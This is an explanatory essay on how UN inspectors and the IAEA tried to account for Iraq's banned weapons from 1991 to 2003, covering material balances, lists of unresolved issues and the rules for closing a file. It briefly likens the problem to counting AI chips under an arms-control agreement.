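# Iraq's unresolved disarmament issues, 1999 to 2003, and when a weapons or AI chip account counts as settled

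## What Iraq had to account for and how a material balance works

From 1991 to 2003, the United Nations worked to rid Iraq of its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to confirm that they were gone. The effort began with the ceasefire after the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. UN inspectors supervised the destruction of a large part of the arsenal. They could not confirm what had happened to much of the rest, because Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret in 1991 and could not, or would not, produce good evidence of this. Between January 1999 and March 2003, the inspectors set out the remaining questions in formal lists, while governments disagreed about how many of them Iraq had to answer. An international agreement that limited AI by counting the specialised chips that AI systems run on would face a similar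 problem, because some chips would drop out of the records and somebody would have to decide whether the count was still good enough.

### The obligations of 1991

Iraq's disarmament duties began with UN Security Council *Resolution 687 (1991)* of 3 April 1991. It required Iraq to accept the destruction, removal or rendering harmless, "under international supervision", of all its chemical and biological weapons, the agents that fill them, ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the facilities that supported these weapons. Iraq also had to renounce nuclear weapons and place its weapon-usable nuclear material in the custody of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects nuclear sites. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for missile, chemical and biological disarmament.

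The Council expected the work to be quick. Iraq had 15 days to declare the locations, amounts and types of everything on the list. The UN Secretary-General had until day 45 to submit a plan, and Iraq was to hand over its weapons within 45 days of the plan's approval.

Iraq's first declarations left out a great deal, and its officials soon began turning inspectors away from sites and moving equipment out of their reach. The Council responded on 15 August with *Resolution 707 (1991)*, which demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" (FFCD) of every banned programme, access to any site or record, and an immediate end to concealing, moving or destroying related items. *Resolution 715 (1991)*, adopted on 11 October, approved plans for ongoing monitoring and verification (OMV), the long-term inspection meant to show that banned activity had not resumed. Iraq called the plans unlawful, according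 to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, and did not accept them until November 1993.

Iraq stood to regain the right to export. Under paragraph 22 of resolution 687, the ban on importing Iraqi goods, including oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation programme for the victims of the invasion and had agreed that Iraq had "completed all actions contemplated in paragraphs 8 to 13", the disarmament paragraphs. This was the first closing rule for the Iraqi account. A closing rule sets the test for when an account counts as settled, who applies the test and what follows. Here the test was complete performance, the Council applied it, and the import ban would then end without any further decision.

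The Security Council never stated a number of missing shells or litres below which it would call the work finished, and it did not spell out in paragraph 22 of resolution 687 what part the inspectors' findings would play. Hans Blix headed the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which replaced UNSCOM. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, Blix (2003) recalled that the paragraph "came to be understood" to require reports from UNSCOM and the IAEA. In its later history of the inspections, UNMOVIC attributed much of the controversy over Iraq's disarmament to the resolution's lack of specifics.

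It also became doubtful that disarming would end the sanctions. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, said that the United States opposed lifting them automatically once Iraq had disarmed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, a chronology of the inspections, that statement removed Iraq's only incentive to cooperate.

### Secret destruction and a hidden programme

In its fullest account of where Iraq's disarmament stood, *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), UNSCOM found that Iraq decided immediately after resolution 687 to keep two-thirds of its operational force of banned missiles. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq also kept more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons. Iraqi officials later said that in early July 1991 Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the country's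 military industries, ordered the destruction of what they had kept. No inspectors were present when it was destroyed. Iraq admitted to this unilateral destruction only in March 1992, and by its own account some of it took place in October 1991, two months after the Security Council had told it to stop destroying such items. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) records that Iraq's stated motive was to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM", but the destruction itself complicated and prolonged the process.

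The biological programme stayed hidden for longer. Until 1 July 1995, Iraq denied having had an offensive programme. It admitted filling weapons with biological agents only that August, after Kamal had defected to Jordan, and then handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm. UNSCOM had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Council. It had generally reached them by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

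### The balance, worked for 819 missiles

Since nobody from outside had watched the secret destruction, UNSCOM fell back on bookkeeping. A material balance compares everything a country acquired, by making or importing it, with everything it used, destroyed or still holds:

acquired = used + destroyed + held + unaccounted for

The last term is whatever amount the evidence for the other terms does not account for. UNSCOM described Iraq as solely responsible for supplying sufficient evidence for both sides of the equation.

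The best-documented case is the Scud-B, a ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres. Iraq bought these missiles abroad and modified many of them to fly about 650 kilometres. It declared that it had imported 819. UNSCOM explained what had happened to them, and how it knew, roughly as follows.

| Declared fate | Missiles | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Firings before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
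| Firings in the war with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents; independent sources corroborated some firings |
| Tests and experiments, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents; independent sources corroborated a number of firings |
| Firings in the Gulf War, January–March 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents; independent sources corroborated nearly all, but disagreed about a small number |
| Supervised destruction, early July 1991 | 48 | UNSCOM verified the destruction as it happened |
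| Secret destruction, mid-July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents; remnants of 83 engines |

The rows add up to the full 819 (8 + 516 + 69 + 93 + 48 + 85), so by Iraq's figures it held nothing and nothing was missing. That proves little, because whoever writes a declaration can choose entries that sum to the right total. The account's credibility depends on the right-hand column, where the rows differ considerably.

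Physical evidence supports only the two destruction rows. Inspectors verified the destruction of 48 missiles on the spot. They also dug up remnants from the secret destruction in 1996 and 1997, and laboratory analysis identified engines from 83 of the 85 missiles. Physical evidence therefore covers 131 missiles, or 16 per cent of the total. The other rows cover 686 firings, and a missile that Iraq fired at Tehran in 1988, for example, left nothing in Iraq to excavate. UNSCOM had only Iraqi documents for the eight early firings. For the Gulf War, it had outside confirmation of almost every launch, which is much stronger evidence, although there was still no wreckage that anyone could examine. For the 585 missiles in the two middle rows, UNSCOM reported that independent sources supported some of the firings but did not say how many.

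With the evidence filled in, the equation becomes 819 = 686 + 131 + 0 + 2. In November 1997 UNSCOM's commissioners said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 missiles had been "effectively accounted for". The word "effectively" is an important qualification, because the accounting for more than four-fifths of the 817 relies on documents with varying degrees of outside support, and UNMOVIC later reopened the question of 14 missiles that Iraq said it had used up as targets.

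### Two kinds of doubt

The two missing engines are doubts of the simplest sort. Iraq declared a total, and the evidence covers slightly less than that total. A different doubt concerns the total itself. If Iraq had bought 900 missiles and declared 819, every row of the table could be true and 81 missiles would still be sitting in a shed. Written out, the real gap has two parts:

real gap = (true total − declared total) + (declared total − items explained)

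A material balance measures only the second bracket. For the Scuds, the first bracket was probably close to zero, because the foreign supplier gave UNSCOM its own data on deliveries and engine serial numbers, and UNSCOM had no evidence to confirm reports of a second supplier. UNSCOM was unusually lucky in this case. In the opening pages of the same report, it warned that in many instances its figures rested "on an acceptance of Iraq's basic declarations", and that it had not verified every declared total.

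The Fahad, an anti-aircraft missile that Iraq converted to hit targets on the ground, is a small example. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of nine, and Iraq declared 21 test flights. But Iraq produced no documents showing how many it had converted, so the total of 30 cannot be checked. The same difficulty affected the whole chemical weapons account. In *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, the report of an expert review for the Council, Celso Amorim (1999) noted that UNSCOM had based its main chemical balances on parameters that Iraq had declared and UNSCOM had not fully verified. For biological weapons, UNSCOM declined to present a balance because it considered that neither side of it had a firm basis.

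Remnants, destruction records and testimony from the people who did the work can establish how much Iraq destroyed, but only production records, purchase records and information from suppliers can establish how much it made or bought. Blix told the Council on 7 March 2003 that even if scientists could measure how much anthrax Iraq had dumped at a disposal site, inspectors would still have to establish how much it had made.

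Iraq declared that it had carried out no banned activity while inspectors were away after 1998, so its declared total for those years was zero. A material balance could not test this claim, because there were no declared quantities to reconcile. With no declared stocks or factories to start from, UNMOVIC had to verify the absence of banned activity by other means, such as interviews, imagery, supplier information and searches.

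### What "unaccounted for" means

On 14 February 2003, Blix told the Council that roughly 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, to take one example, were still unaccounted for. UNMOVIC had drawn that figure from a document Iraq supplied. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," he said, but he could not exclude the possibility either.

Both halves of that statement follow from the arithmetic, because the balance gives the same number whether Iraq hid the agent, poured it into the ground in 1991 without writing down how much, used more of it against Iran than its papers showed, or never made as much as those papers implied. Later science could not reliably tell these cases apart either. Iraq proposed technical methods for measuring the anthrax and the nerve-agent ingredients that it said it had dumped, but UNMOVIC's experts were "not very hopeful" of assessing quantities poured away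 years before.

The number still counted against Iraq because Iraq bore the burden of proof. Under the Council's system, as UNSCOM described it, Iraq had to disclose everything, inspectors had to verify what it disclosed, and destruction under supervision came last. In August 1998 Iraq tried to reverse this burden, insisting that UNSCOM either demonstrate that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, arguing that Iraq controlled access to the most fundamental information and that reversing the burden would make serious error likely. Putting the burden on the inspected country is hard to fault as a rule for inspections, but it meant that Iraq could be in breach for failing to prove destruction even if no weapons had survived. A list of such failures is easily misread as an inventory of weapons.

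If Iraq really had destroyed both the weapons and the records, it could never meet a standard of full proof, however willing it became. Blix conceded in the February briefing that Iraq might not find it easy to provide the evidence in all cases, but he maintained that finding it was not the inspectors' job. UNSCOM had been less sympathetic, with some reason. Iraq had repeatedly said that particular documents no longer existed, and then inspectors had found them or Iraq had produced them. In January 1999, UNSCOM firmly believed that relevant documents were still in the country.

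### From one withdrawal to the next

The lists of open questions date from the years between two departures of the inspectors.

- 16 December 1998: UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their staff from Iraq, hours before the United States and Britain began air strikes over its refusal to cooperate.
- 29 January 1999: UNSCOM's report, including its list of priority issues, became an official Council document. The next day the Council set up three review panels under Amorim, Brazil's ambassador.
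- 27 March 1999: Amorim's panel on disarmament and monitoring reported.
- 17 December 1999: in resolution 1284 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC and held out a suspension of sanctions in return for cooperation.
- 27 January 2000: Iraq announced that it would not deal with Blix, the newly appointed chairman, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Iraq-Crisis Chronology*.
- 16 September 2002: Iraq agreed to the inspectors' return, a date that ABC 17 News' *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts* gives.
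- 8 November 2002: the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, with a threat of "serious consequences" if Iraq did not disarm.
- 27 November 2002: inspections resumed after almost four years.
- 7 December 2002: Iraq delivered a new declaration, a large one, in which Blix found little fresh evidence on the open questions.
- 7 March 2003: Blix offered Council members UNMOVIC's working document on the unresolved issues.
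- 17 March 2003: UNMOVIC gave Council members its draft work programme and, on the same day, ordered its inspectors out.
- 18 March 2003: the inspectors left. By the count in the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA 237 at 148. The war began the next day.

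## UNSCOM's priority issues of January 1999

The first of the formal lists reached the Security Council in January 1999. UNSCOM had drafted it the previous June, seven weeks after warning the Council of the dangers of such a list. In an April 1998 report, published as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1998), UNSCOM named priorities in each weapons area but refused to treat them as "a finite list". It feared that Iraq would address the listed items and withhold anything else it knew. It also expected the list to replace the Council's resolutions as the standard of proof, leaving inspectors, rather than Iraq, to establish the basic facts. Inter Press Service reported that the United States and Britain had until recently opposed giving Iraq a list on similar grounds.

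Other governments wanted to know what Iraq still had to do. According to the Arms Control Association, a deal in the Council over the nuclear file provided for Richard Butler, UNSCOM's executive chairman, to give members a technical briefing. When the briefing ended on 4 June, Butler handed out an informal paper headed "Disarmament issues", which he called a road map. He later attached it to his report on a visit to Baghdad, *Letter dated 16 June 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998). Inter Press Service reported that some ambassadors, including Amorim, wanted considerably more detail.

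UNSCOM then developed the paper for a comprehensive review of Iraq's compliance that the Council had offered to hold. Butler submitted the result on 25 January 1999. The ambassadors of Slovenia and the Netherlands asked for it to be circulated "for the sake of greater transparency" (Türk and van Walsum, 1999, *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*).

### How UNSCOM chose the issues

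UNSCOM limited its priority issues mostly to weapons it could not account for. It left out research, production capacity and foreign procurement, although Iraq was required to disclose all three fully and many questions about them remained open. UNSCOM was still waiting for a number of governments to answer its requests for information on procurement.

UNSCOM also ranked items within each area. In the missile area, it concentrated on missiles, launchers, warheads and propellant, and treated guidance instruments and fuelling vehicles as secondary, provided that Iraq could account solidly for the key items. In October 1998, in another United Nations *Note by the Secretary General* (1998), UNSCOM explained that it had chosen its chemical weapons issues because they covered Iraq's most advanced weapons and capabilities, and because settling them would raise confidence in other parts of the account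 where gaps remained.

Some items were on the list mainly for what they could reveal about others. Butler conceded at a press briefing that propellant mattered less than warheads (summarised in United Nations, 1998). UNSCOM kept the propellant on the list because it believed only banned missiles could use it, so a hidden stock would suggest hidden missiles.

The January list had eleven entries.

| Area | Open issue | What UNSCOM still wanted |
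|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Special warheads, made to carry chemical or biological agents | Explanations for nerve-agent traces and for conflicts with the declared destruction |
| Missiles | About 50 conventional warheads | A reason why excavation had found no remnants |
| Missiles | Over 500 tonnes of propellant | Records of its destruction |
| Missiles | Seven Iraqi-made missiles | Physical evidence of their destruction |
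| Missiles | Major parts for Iraqi-made missiles | Physical evidence and documents |
| Chemical | Munitions used in the 1980s | An Air Force document that Iraq had taken from an inspector |
| Chemical | 550 shells filled with mustard agent | Evidence of what had happened to them |
| Chemical | About 500 R-400 aerial bombs | Field checks of new Iraqi records on tail sections |
| Chemical | The nerve agent VX | Evidence about production in 1990 and about filling weapons |
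| Chemical | Production equipment | Field checks of Iraq's account of its movements |
| Biological | The whole programme | A complete and verifiable disclosure |

UNSCOM did not apply its method strictly. It included production equipment, which is capacity rather than a weapon, and its biological entry excluded nothing. The priority issues also changed between June 1998 and January 1999. Inspectors found the Air Force document only in July 1998, and its figures implied that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, which undermined the starting point of the chemical account. In June, UNSCOM had also said that it could not report Iraq's disarmament complete until it could conclude that concealment had stopped. In January, it did not list concealment as a separate priority issue and covered Iraq's obstruction in an annex.

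### Why the biological entry covered everything

Inspectors can identify missing weapons only if they trust the rest of the account. In July 1998 a team of international experts reviewed Iraq's declared biological balance and could not verify any component of it for the bombs, the missile warheads, the four agents they examined or the growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. They advised against any further review until Iraq promised new and substantive information, and called any other approach a waste of time, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 5 August 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998).

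A week after that meeting, a senior Iraqi official reversed part of the declaration. Iraq had said that it filled five warheads with anthrax and sixteen with botulinum toxin, but he now said that it had filled sixteen with anthrax and five with botulinum toxin. UNSCOM's October report pointed out that this contradicted three years of accounts from the people who had filled and destroyed the warheads.

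In June, Butler's paper had divided the biological file into materials, agents and munitions, with a balance for each. But by January UNSCOM was asking, as "a matter of absolute first priority", for a complete disclosure that it would then assess, which restated Iraq's original obligation without narrowing it.

Iraq considered the matter finished. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Foreign Minister of Iraq* (1998) records a complaint made in June by Amir Al-Saadi, an adviser to Saddam Hussein, that UNSCOM was asking about the programme's structure, political decisions and concepts of use, which he called irrelevant to disarmament. He had a point, since the answers would not lead inspectors directly to weapons. But these questions were among the few ways to test whether Iraq had declared the whole programme, because Iraq said that it had destroyed its production records in 1991 and had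 reconstructed many of its figures from memory.

### The closing rule

Before presenting the January list, UNSCOM told the Council that Iraq had to resolve the priority issues because they were "the necessary conditions for an acceptable material balance" in each weapons area. Resolving them would considerably increase UNSCOM's confidence, but it would not fully account for everything that resolution 687 covered. If Iraq failed to resolve them, the questions that UNSCOM had set aside would probably become more important, and the Council would have to consider what the failure meant for Iraq's compliance and for future monitoring.

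The January rule offered Iraq less than Butler had offered in June. He had then told reporters that if Iraq completed the listed tasks and UNSCOM verified them, UNSCOM would be able to make the report needed to end the import ban under paragraph 22. His written paper was already more guarded, describing the tasks only as "necessary" to such a report. The January rule did not mention a paragraph 22 report, and UNSCOM wrote that it was "an open question" whether anyone would eventually pursue the issues it had set aside.

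### What a missing record implies

The rule depends on UNSCOM's argument that resolving the priority issues would make it easier to treat other unverified items as unimportant, while failure to resolve them would point to "more ominous explanations" for the other items. This inference is sound only if a government with nothing to hide would have been noticeably less likely to fail than one that was hiding something.

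How much a missing record should raise suspicion depends on how often an honest government would also fail to produce it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Iraq has kept banned weapons, and that a government hiding weapons would fail to produce a particular record 95 times in 100. If an honest government would fail 20 times in 100, Iraq's failure should raise the inspector's suspicion to 54 per cent. If an honest government had burned most of its files and would fail 80 times in 100, the same failure should raise it only to 23 per cent.

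UNSCOM had reasons to think the records existed. Iraq had repeatedly denied having documents that later turned up, and in July 1998 it produced records on the R-400 bombs that UNSCOM found satisfactory. It was also reasonable for suspicion about one weapon to extend to others, because the same government had hidden material from all the programmes.

UNSCOM had chosen many of the priority issues because Iraq's secret destruction had left little to examine. In July 1998 international experts concluded that inspectors might never establish even a rough balance for missile guidance parts, because of how Iraq had destroyed them and because its inventories were so incomplete. Iraq was likely to fail to account for the parts whether or not it had kept any, so its failure would be weak evidence that it had.

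UNSCOM's rule also gave no guidance on telling one kind of failure from another. If nobody has seen a record since 1991, its absence is weak evidence of anything. The Air Force document was stronger evidence, because an inspector had held it before Iraq took it away. But Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, said he would not return it because it concerned the war with Iran, which lay outside UNSCOM's mandate, so his refusal did not necessarily mean that Iraq was hiding bombs. The VX traces on warhead fragments were stronger evidence still, since they contradicted Iraq's statement that it had never put VX into weapons. But they were evidence of a false declaration about the past, and the fragments came from warheads that Iraq had already destroyed.

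### Where the questions could stop

Under the January rule, if Iraq failed to settle the priority issues, more questions mattered, and even settling them did not guarantee that the questions would end. Iraq had already complained to Council members in June 1998 that UNSCOM raised a new issue each time it settled an old one (Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi, 1998, *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq*). It said UNSCOM had moved from missile engines and launchers to warheads, then to propellant, then to Iraq's own production of parts. In the chemical file, it said, UNSCOM had named seven outstanding issues in February 1997, settled five and then added two more.

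The Iraqi delegation also used UNSCOM's own words from June 1995 to argue against it. UNSCOM had reported then that the remaining missile and chemical questions were too small to affect its assessment of whether Iraq had disarmed in those areas, and that a verified account of every element was "beyond the realm of possibility". The quotation was accurate, but it dates from two months before Kamal's defection, which forced UNSCOM to revise such conclusions. UNSCOM had tried a more lenient standard for settling issues, but had applied it too early.

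In June 1998 Butler told reporters that UNSCOM might never account for every conventional warhead that Iraq said it had destroyed, and that the Council might have to consider how much was acceptable. The Council discussed the point inconclusively. Butler said the question moved the matter from the technical area into the political one, and only the Council had the authority to accept a gap in UNSCOM's accounting.

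### Iraq's demand of August 1998

Aziz rejected the list in June but agreed to a two-month schedule of work on most of it. He excluded the extent of VX production, the propellant and Iraq's concealment. The work produced some results, especially on the special warheads. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 45 of them, and UNSCOM could now account for the destruction of 43 to 45.

When the two men met again in Baghdad on 3 August, Butler proposed another four to five weeks of intensive work to close the missile and chemical issues before his October report. Aziz refused. He said only two questions mattered: whether Iraq still had banned weapons and whether it could still make them. He said the answer to both was no, and that Butler should either report this to the Council at once or show Iraq any evidence to the contrary. Butler answered that he had no authority to accept "disarmament by declaration"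 and that Iraq had no right to decide which issues were minor. He added that an unverified report would not be credible and so would not get the sanctions lifted. Aziz called further work "useless", and two days later Iraq's leadership suspended cooperation, promising only that monitoring could continue.

Aziz's rule did offer a way to finish, since the account would close unless inspectors could show that Iraq had kept something. But in 1994 the same rule would have required UNSCOM to report that Iraq could not make biological weapons, while Al-Hakam, the main plant that had produced them, was still standing and Iraq was denying its purpose. Iraq's complaint about secrecy was more reasonable. Riyadh al-Qaysi, a senior foreign ministry official, pointed out that a defendant in a criminal trial could at least examine the evidence. Butler said that he had a fair idea of the missing quantities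 but would not reveal them, because it was for Iraq to declare them. Withholding the figures prevented Iraq from writing a declaration to fit them, but it would also leave an honest government guessing what would satisfy the inspectors.

### The dispute in the Council

The Council disagreed about closing files even before the Baghdad talks failed. Disarmament Diplomacy reported that the Council was split over the nuclear file in late July and took no action, and that Bill Richardson, the US ambassador, saw "no reason to close" the file. Russia, France and China were the permanent members most sympathetic to easing the sanctions, but they did not defend Iraq's refusal to cooperate. On 9 September the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1194, which condemned the refusal, halted the regular sanctions reviews and offered the comprehensive review if Iraq resumed full cooperation.

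The members then disagreed about what that review could lead to. On 30 October, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Joins UN Condemnation of Iraq*, the United States blocked a proposal, backed by Russia, France and China, to consider lifting sanctions if Iraq agreed to cooperate with the inspectors. The next day Iraq stopped UNSCOM's monitoring as well, and on 5 November the Council condemned that too, again unanimously. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1999), Aziz later told the Secretary-General that the Council's deliberations had given Iraq no clear picture of how the review would lead to paragraph 22.

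According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, by early 1999 Russia, France and China were calling for the Council to lift the sanctions and rely on monitoring to prevent rearmament, while the United States and Britain still insisted on full disarmament first. Iraq had offered in June 1998 to keep answering questions about old weapons after the import ban ended. The main argument against accepting that offer was UNSCOM's experience that Iraq had hidden a large part of its banned capabilities even while the monitoring system was operating, in ways UNSCOM did not yet fully understand.

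## The nuclear file, treated as closed with questions left

UNSCOM kept its files open partly because Iraq could not produce records. The IAEA was also missing records: it never obtained Iraq's drawings of a nuclear weapon, and Iraq claimed to have destroyed many of the relevant papers in 1991 and 1992. Even so, the IAEA (2003) told the Security Council that, as of December 1998, there were "no unresolved disarmament issues in the nuclear area". It had applied a different test from UNSCOM's and was dealing with a different kind of weapon.

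### How the inspectors built their picture

Iraq at first declared in 1991 that it had nothing relevant to nuclear weapons, but it had spent more than three billion dollars on a secret programme, code-named PC-3, which aimed to produce a first bomb that year. In *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, Dillon and Baute, who had each led the IAEA's inspection team for Iraq, describe how the agency pieced the programme together.

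In September 1991 inspectors found trunks of technical papers in a Baghdad office building. Iraqi officials took the papers by force, removed some, and returned the rest early the next morning. The returned papers included about 1,300 of the 1,574 technical reports that PC-3 had issued. Papers from Kamel's farm, and others that Iraq handed over after his defection, made the set almost complete.

The inspectors also checked whether the parts of the programme matched in scale. Iraq's preferred way of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation, for which it was building two plants. Together they would have produced about 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year from natural uranium, enough for one bomb of the type Iraq was designing. The other major facilities were consistent with that scale. A feed plant much larger than the known enrichment plants needed would have suggested that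 Iraq had another enrichment plant somewhere.

The IAEA then compared its findings with Iraq's account. It rejected a 74-page "full, final and complete" declaration and spent two years getting one of more than 2,000 pages from Iraq.

### The IAEA's test

The agency set out its conclusions in October 1997. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Saddam's Iraq* (2000), a hearing record, reprints the main passages, which amount to a test with four parts:

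- The inspectors had a "technically coherent picture" of the past programme, from buying uranium to designing a bomb.
- They saw no indications of significant discrepancies between that picture and Iraq's declaration.
- They had verified all the research reactor fuel, including the highly enriched uranium that Iraq had planned to divert to a bomb, and had removed it from the country.
- They saw no indications that Iraq could still produce weapon-usable material in amounts "of any practical significance".

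Only the finding about reactor fuel rests on a material balance. The others depend on consistency and on an absence of warning signs.

The phrase "practical significance" allows for some undetected equipment, and Dillon and Baute's figures show why that might be tolerable. Iraq had built and run a single modern centrifuge, a spinning machine that enriches uranium, with an output of about 2 units of enrichment work a year. Making one kilogram of weapon-usable uranium from natural uranium takes about 200 units:

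kilograms per year = number of machines × 2 ÷ 200

A set of 50 centrifuges, the size Iraq had designed, would make half a kilogram of highly enriched uranium a year, so 20 kilograms would take 40 years. But partly enriched feed would shorten that considerably, and Iraq still had about 1.8 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.6 per cent, according to the IAEA's *International Atomic Energy Agency Inspectors Conduct Nuclear Materials Inspections in Iraq* (2000). A few hidden centrifuges were therefore tolerable only while that uranium stayed under seal.

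The IAEA allowed for a remote possibility that Iraq had duplicate facilities the agency did not know about, and it said it could not rule out hidden centrifuge parts or copies of weapons documents. It described the decision about how much of this uncertainty to accept as "a policy judgement".

### What stayed open

In October 1997 the IAEA listed five matters that Iraq had not cleared up. By the following April Iraq had settled two of them by describing its post-war procurement system and summarising the programme's technical achievements. In *Letter Dated 7 October 1998 from the Secretary-General Addressed to the President*, Kofi Annan (1998) forwarded a report in which the agency regrouped the remaining matters under three headings: missing technical documents, outside help and proof that Iraq had abandoned the programme. The agency explained each more fully in a report for Amorim's panel,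 and Annan (1999) passed that report to the Council in *Lettre datée du 8 février 1999, adressée au Président*.

The missing documents included drawings of the bomb and its main components. Iraq said it had never got far enough to need detailed drawings. It had also handed over very few of the centrifuge drawings it had obtained from abroad. Some of these showed a far more powerful machine, on which Iraq said it had done little work. The IAEA found this credible because Iraq could have spared little time or money for the work.

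The doubt about outside help concerned only one unidentified foreigner. Letters among the papers from Kamel's farm showed that, in about October 1990, this person had offered to sell Iraq help with designing a bomb, producing weapon-usable material and buying critical parts. Iraq said it had ignored the offer for fear of exposing the programme. The IAEA had no evidence to the contrary, but it could not trace the person to check.

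The IAEA wanted a government decision ending the programme as proof that Iraq had abandoned it. Iraq produced orders giving new work to the organisations involved, including one that dissolved PC-3 in early 1992, but insisted that no general decree existed. It argued that it would gladly hand over such a decree if there were one. The IAEA accepted this argument on the assumption that Iraq had decided to end the programme before the middle of 1991, presumably because a later date would have shown that the programme continued after the ceasefire. Iraq had also failed to pass the criminal laws that the monitoring plan required.

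### How the monitoring plan absorbed the doubt

The IAEA based its monitoring plan on unfavorable assumptions about the questions still unanswered. It assumed that Iraq could build an implosion bomb, in which explosives compress a core of nuclear material, and that it had kept documents, samples of important components and perhaps some unenriched uranium. It also assumed that if Iraq acquired suitable material or technology, it could use them to make weapons. The agency acknowledged that these assumptions came from reasoning rather than concrete signs.

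Under this approach, the missing drawings no longer made much difference to what inspectors had to do. If Iraq produced them, inspectors would learn more about the past but would still have to look for hidden enrichment plants and smuggled material. The IAEA could keep investigating the old questions while it monitored, because both jobs used unannounced inspections, interviews and environmental samples. In the six months to October 1998 it made 243 monitoring inspections at some 137 locations, 37 of them new. It told the Council that this work would be largely unaffected if members decided that Iraq had met its nuclear obligations.

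The plan had two acknowledged weaknesses. Inspectors would struggle to find weapon-usable material that Iraq bought or stole abroad, and would have to rely heavily on international controls. The plan also depended on full access. In August 1998 Iraq confined monitoring to sites it routinely declared and ordered its staff not to answer questions about the old programme. The IAEA reported that this significantly reduced the assurance it could give.

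### How the wording hardened

In October 1997 the IAEA said its investigation had reached "a point of diminishing returns", but denied that it was "closing the books". In May 1998 the Council asked for a status report. The agency's July report focused on whether the open questions would prevent it from carrying out its monitoring plan, which is a much easier question than whether Iraq had disclosed everything. The IAEA warned, in a passage that the UN Security Council (1998) circulated again in August, that the plan was "critically dependent" on its rights of access. According to Disarmament Diplomacy, Russia argued that the July report meant the file could be closed.

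In October 1998 and February 1999 the IAEA repeated that the open questions would not by themselves prevent full monitoring. It left the Council to decide whether Iraq had complied. By March 2003 it was describing the same position as having "no unresolved disarmament issues", though it still mentioned the questions.

No new evidence from Iraq explains the firmer wording. The IAEA reported that a visit in December 1998 had produced no substantial clarification, and Iraq's declaration of December 2002 added nothing significant on the old questions. The agency had separated questions whose answers would improve its knowledge from issues that required more disarmament. The distinction is defensible, but UNSCOM did not draw it in the same way. A missing document that the IAEA could record as a gap in the history could keep an UNSCOM file open.

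### Could a coherent picture be wrong?

The Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the IAEA was again too confident about Iraq. Its president, Paul Leventhal, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the agency had been confidently wrong before. In August 1990 the agency's head of safeguards, the routine checks on declared nuclear material, called Iraq's cooperation "exemplary". In 1992 the leader of the agency's inspection team said Iraq's nuclear programme was "at zero". In 1993 Blix, then the agency's director general, said the Iraqis had "never touched" their highly enriched uranium. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had begun cutting up that uranium fuel for a crash programme to build a bomb.

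Leventhal also objected that much of the information about the nuclear program came from papers Iraq had chosen to supply. One of these, a progress report from January 1991, suggested that Iraq had made less headway on the explosive parts of the bomb than inspectors had thought. Leventhal said an IAEA official conceded that forensic tests of the report's authenticity had been "uncertain". Iraq had made and tested bomb components, but inspectors had found hardly any of them. Leventhal thought the IAEA had shifted the burden of proof from Iraq to the inspectors.

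Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, replied in June 1998 that verification rested "on evidence and not upon trust". He said the agency checked Iraq's claims against documents, information from supplier states and excavations. He added that monitoring was not passive, since inspectors would keep searching for hidden assets. He declined to answer the institute's five specific points. Dillon and Baute later blamed the failure before 1991 on the safeguards system, which had not equipped the agency to look for undeclared material and activities.

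Their explanation works for 1990 but not for the mistakes of 1992 and 1993, when the agency already had the right to go anywhere in Iraq. The monitoring plan is the better defence, because it did not require complete knowledge of Iraq's nuclear programme. The two sides nearly agreed on several facts. The US intelligence report *1 January Through 30 June 1998* concluded that Iraq was still hiding nuclear documents and probably some equipment, and the IAEA's plan was already based on a similar assumption. Leventhal and the agency also both feared smuggled bomb material.

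They disagreed mainly about whether monitoring would last. Leventhal and his colleague Steven Dolley predicted that Iraq would stop cooperating once the sanctions ended, and that nobody would then be able to pursue the unanswered questions. Iraq's restrictions of August 1998 gave this prediction some support, although Iraq imposed them while the sanctions were still in force and it had gained little from cooperating.

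### Four years without inspectors

The IAEA kept its conclusions about Iraq's past nuclear activities after the inspectors withdrew, but in February 1999 it told the Council that it could no longer give any assurance that Iraq was complying. For the next four years, its only work inside Iraq was a yearly check on the sealed uranium, according to a January 2003 update that the Acronym Institute reproduced. The agency also studied satellite images but did not consider them a substitute for inspections.

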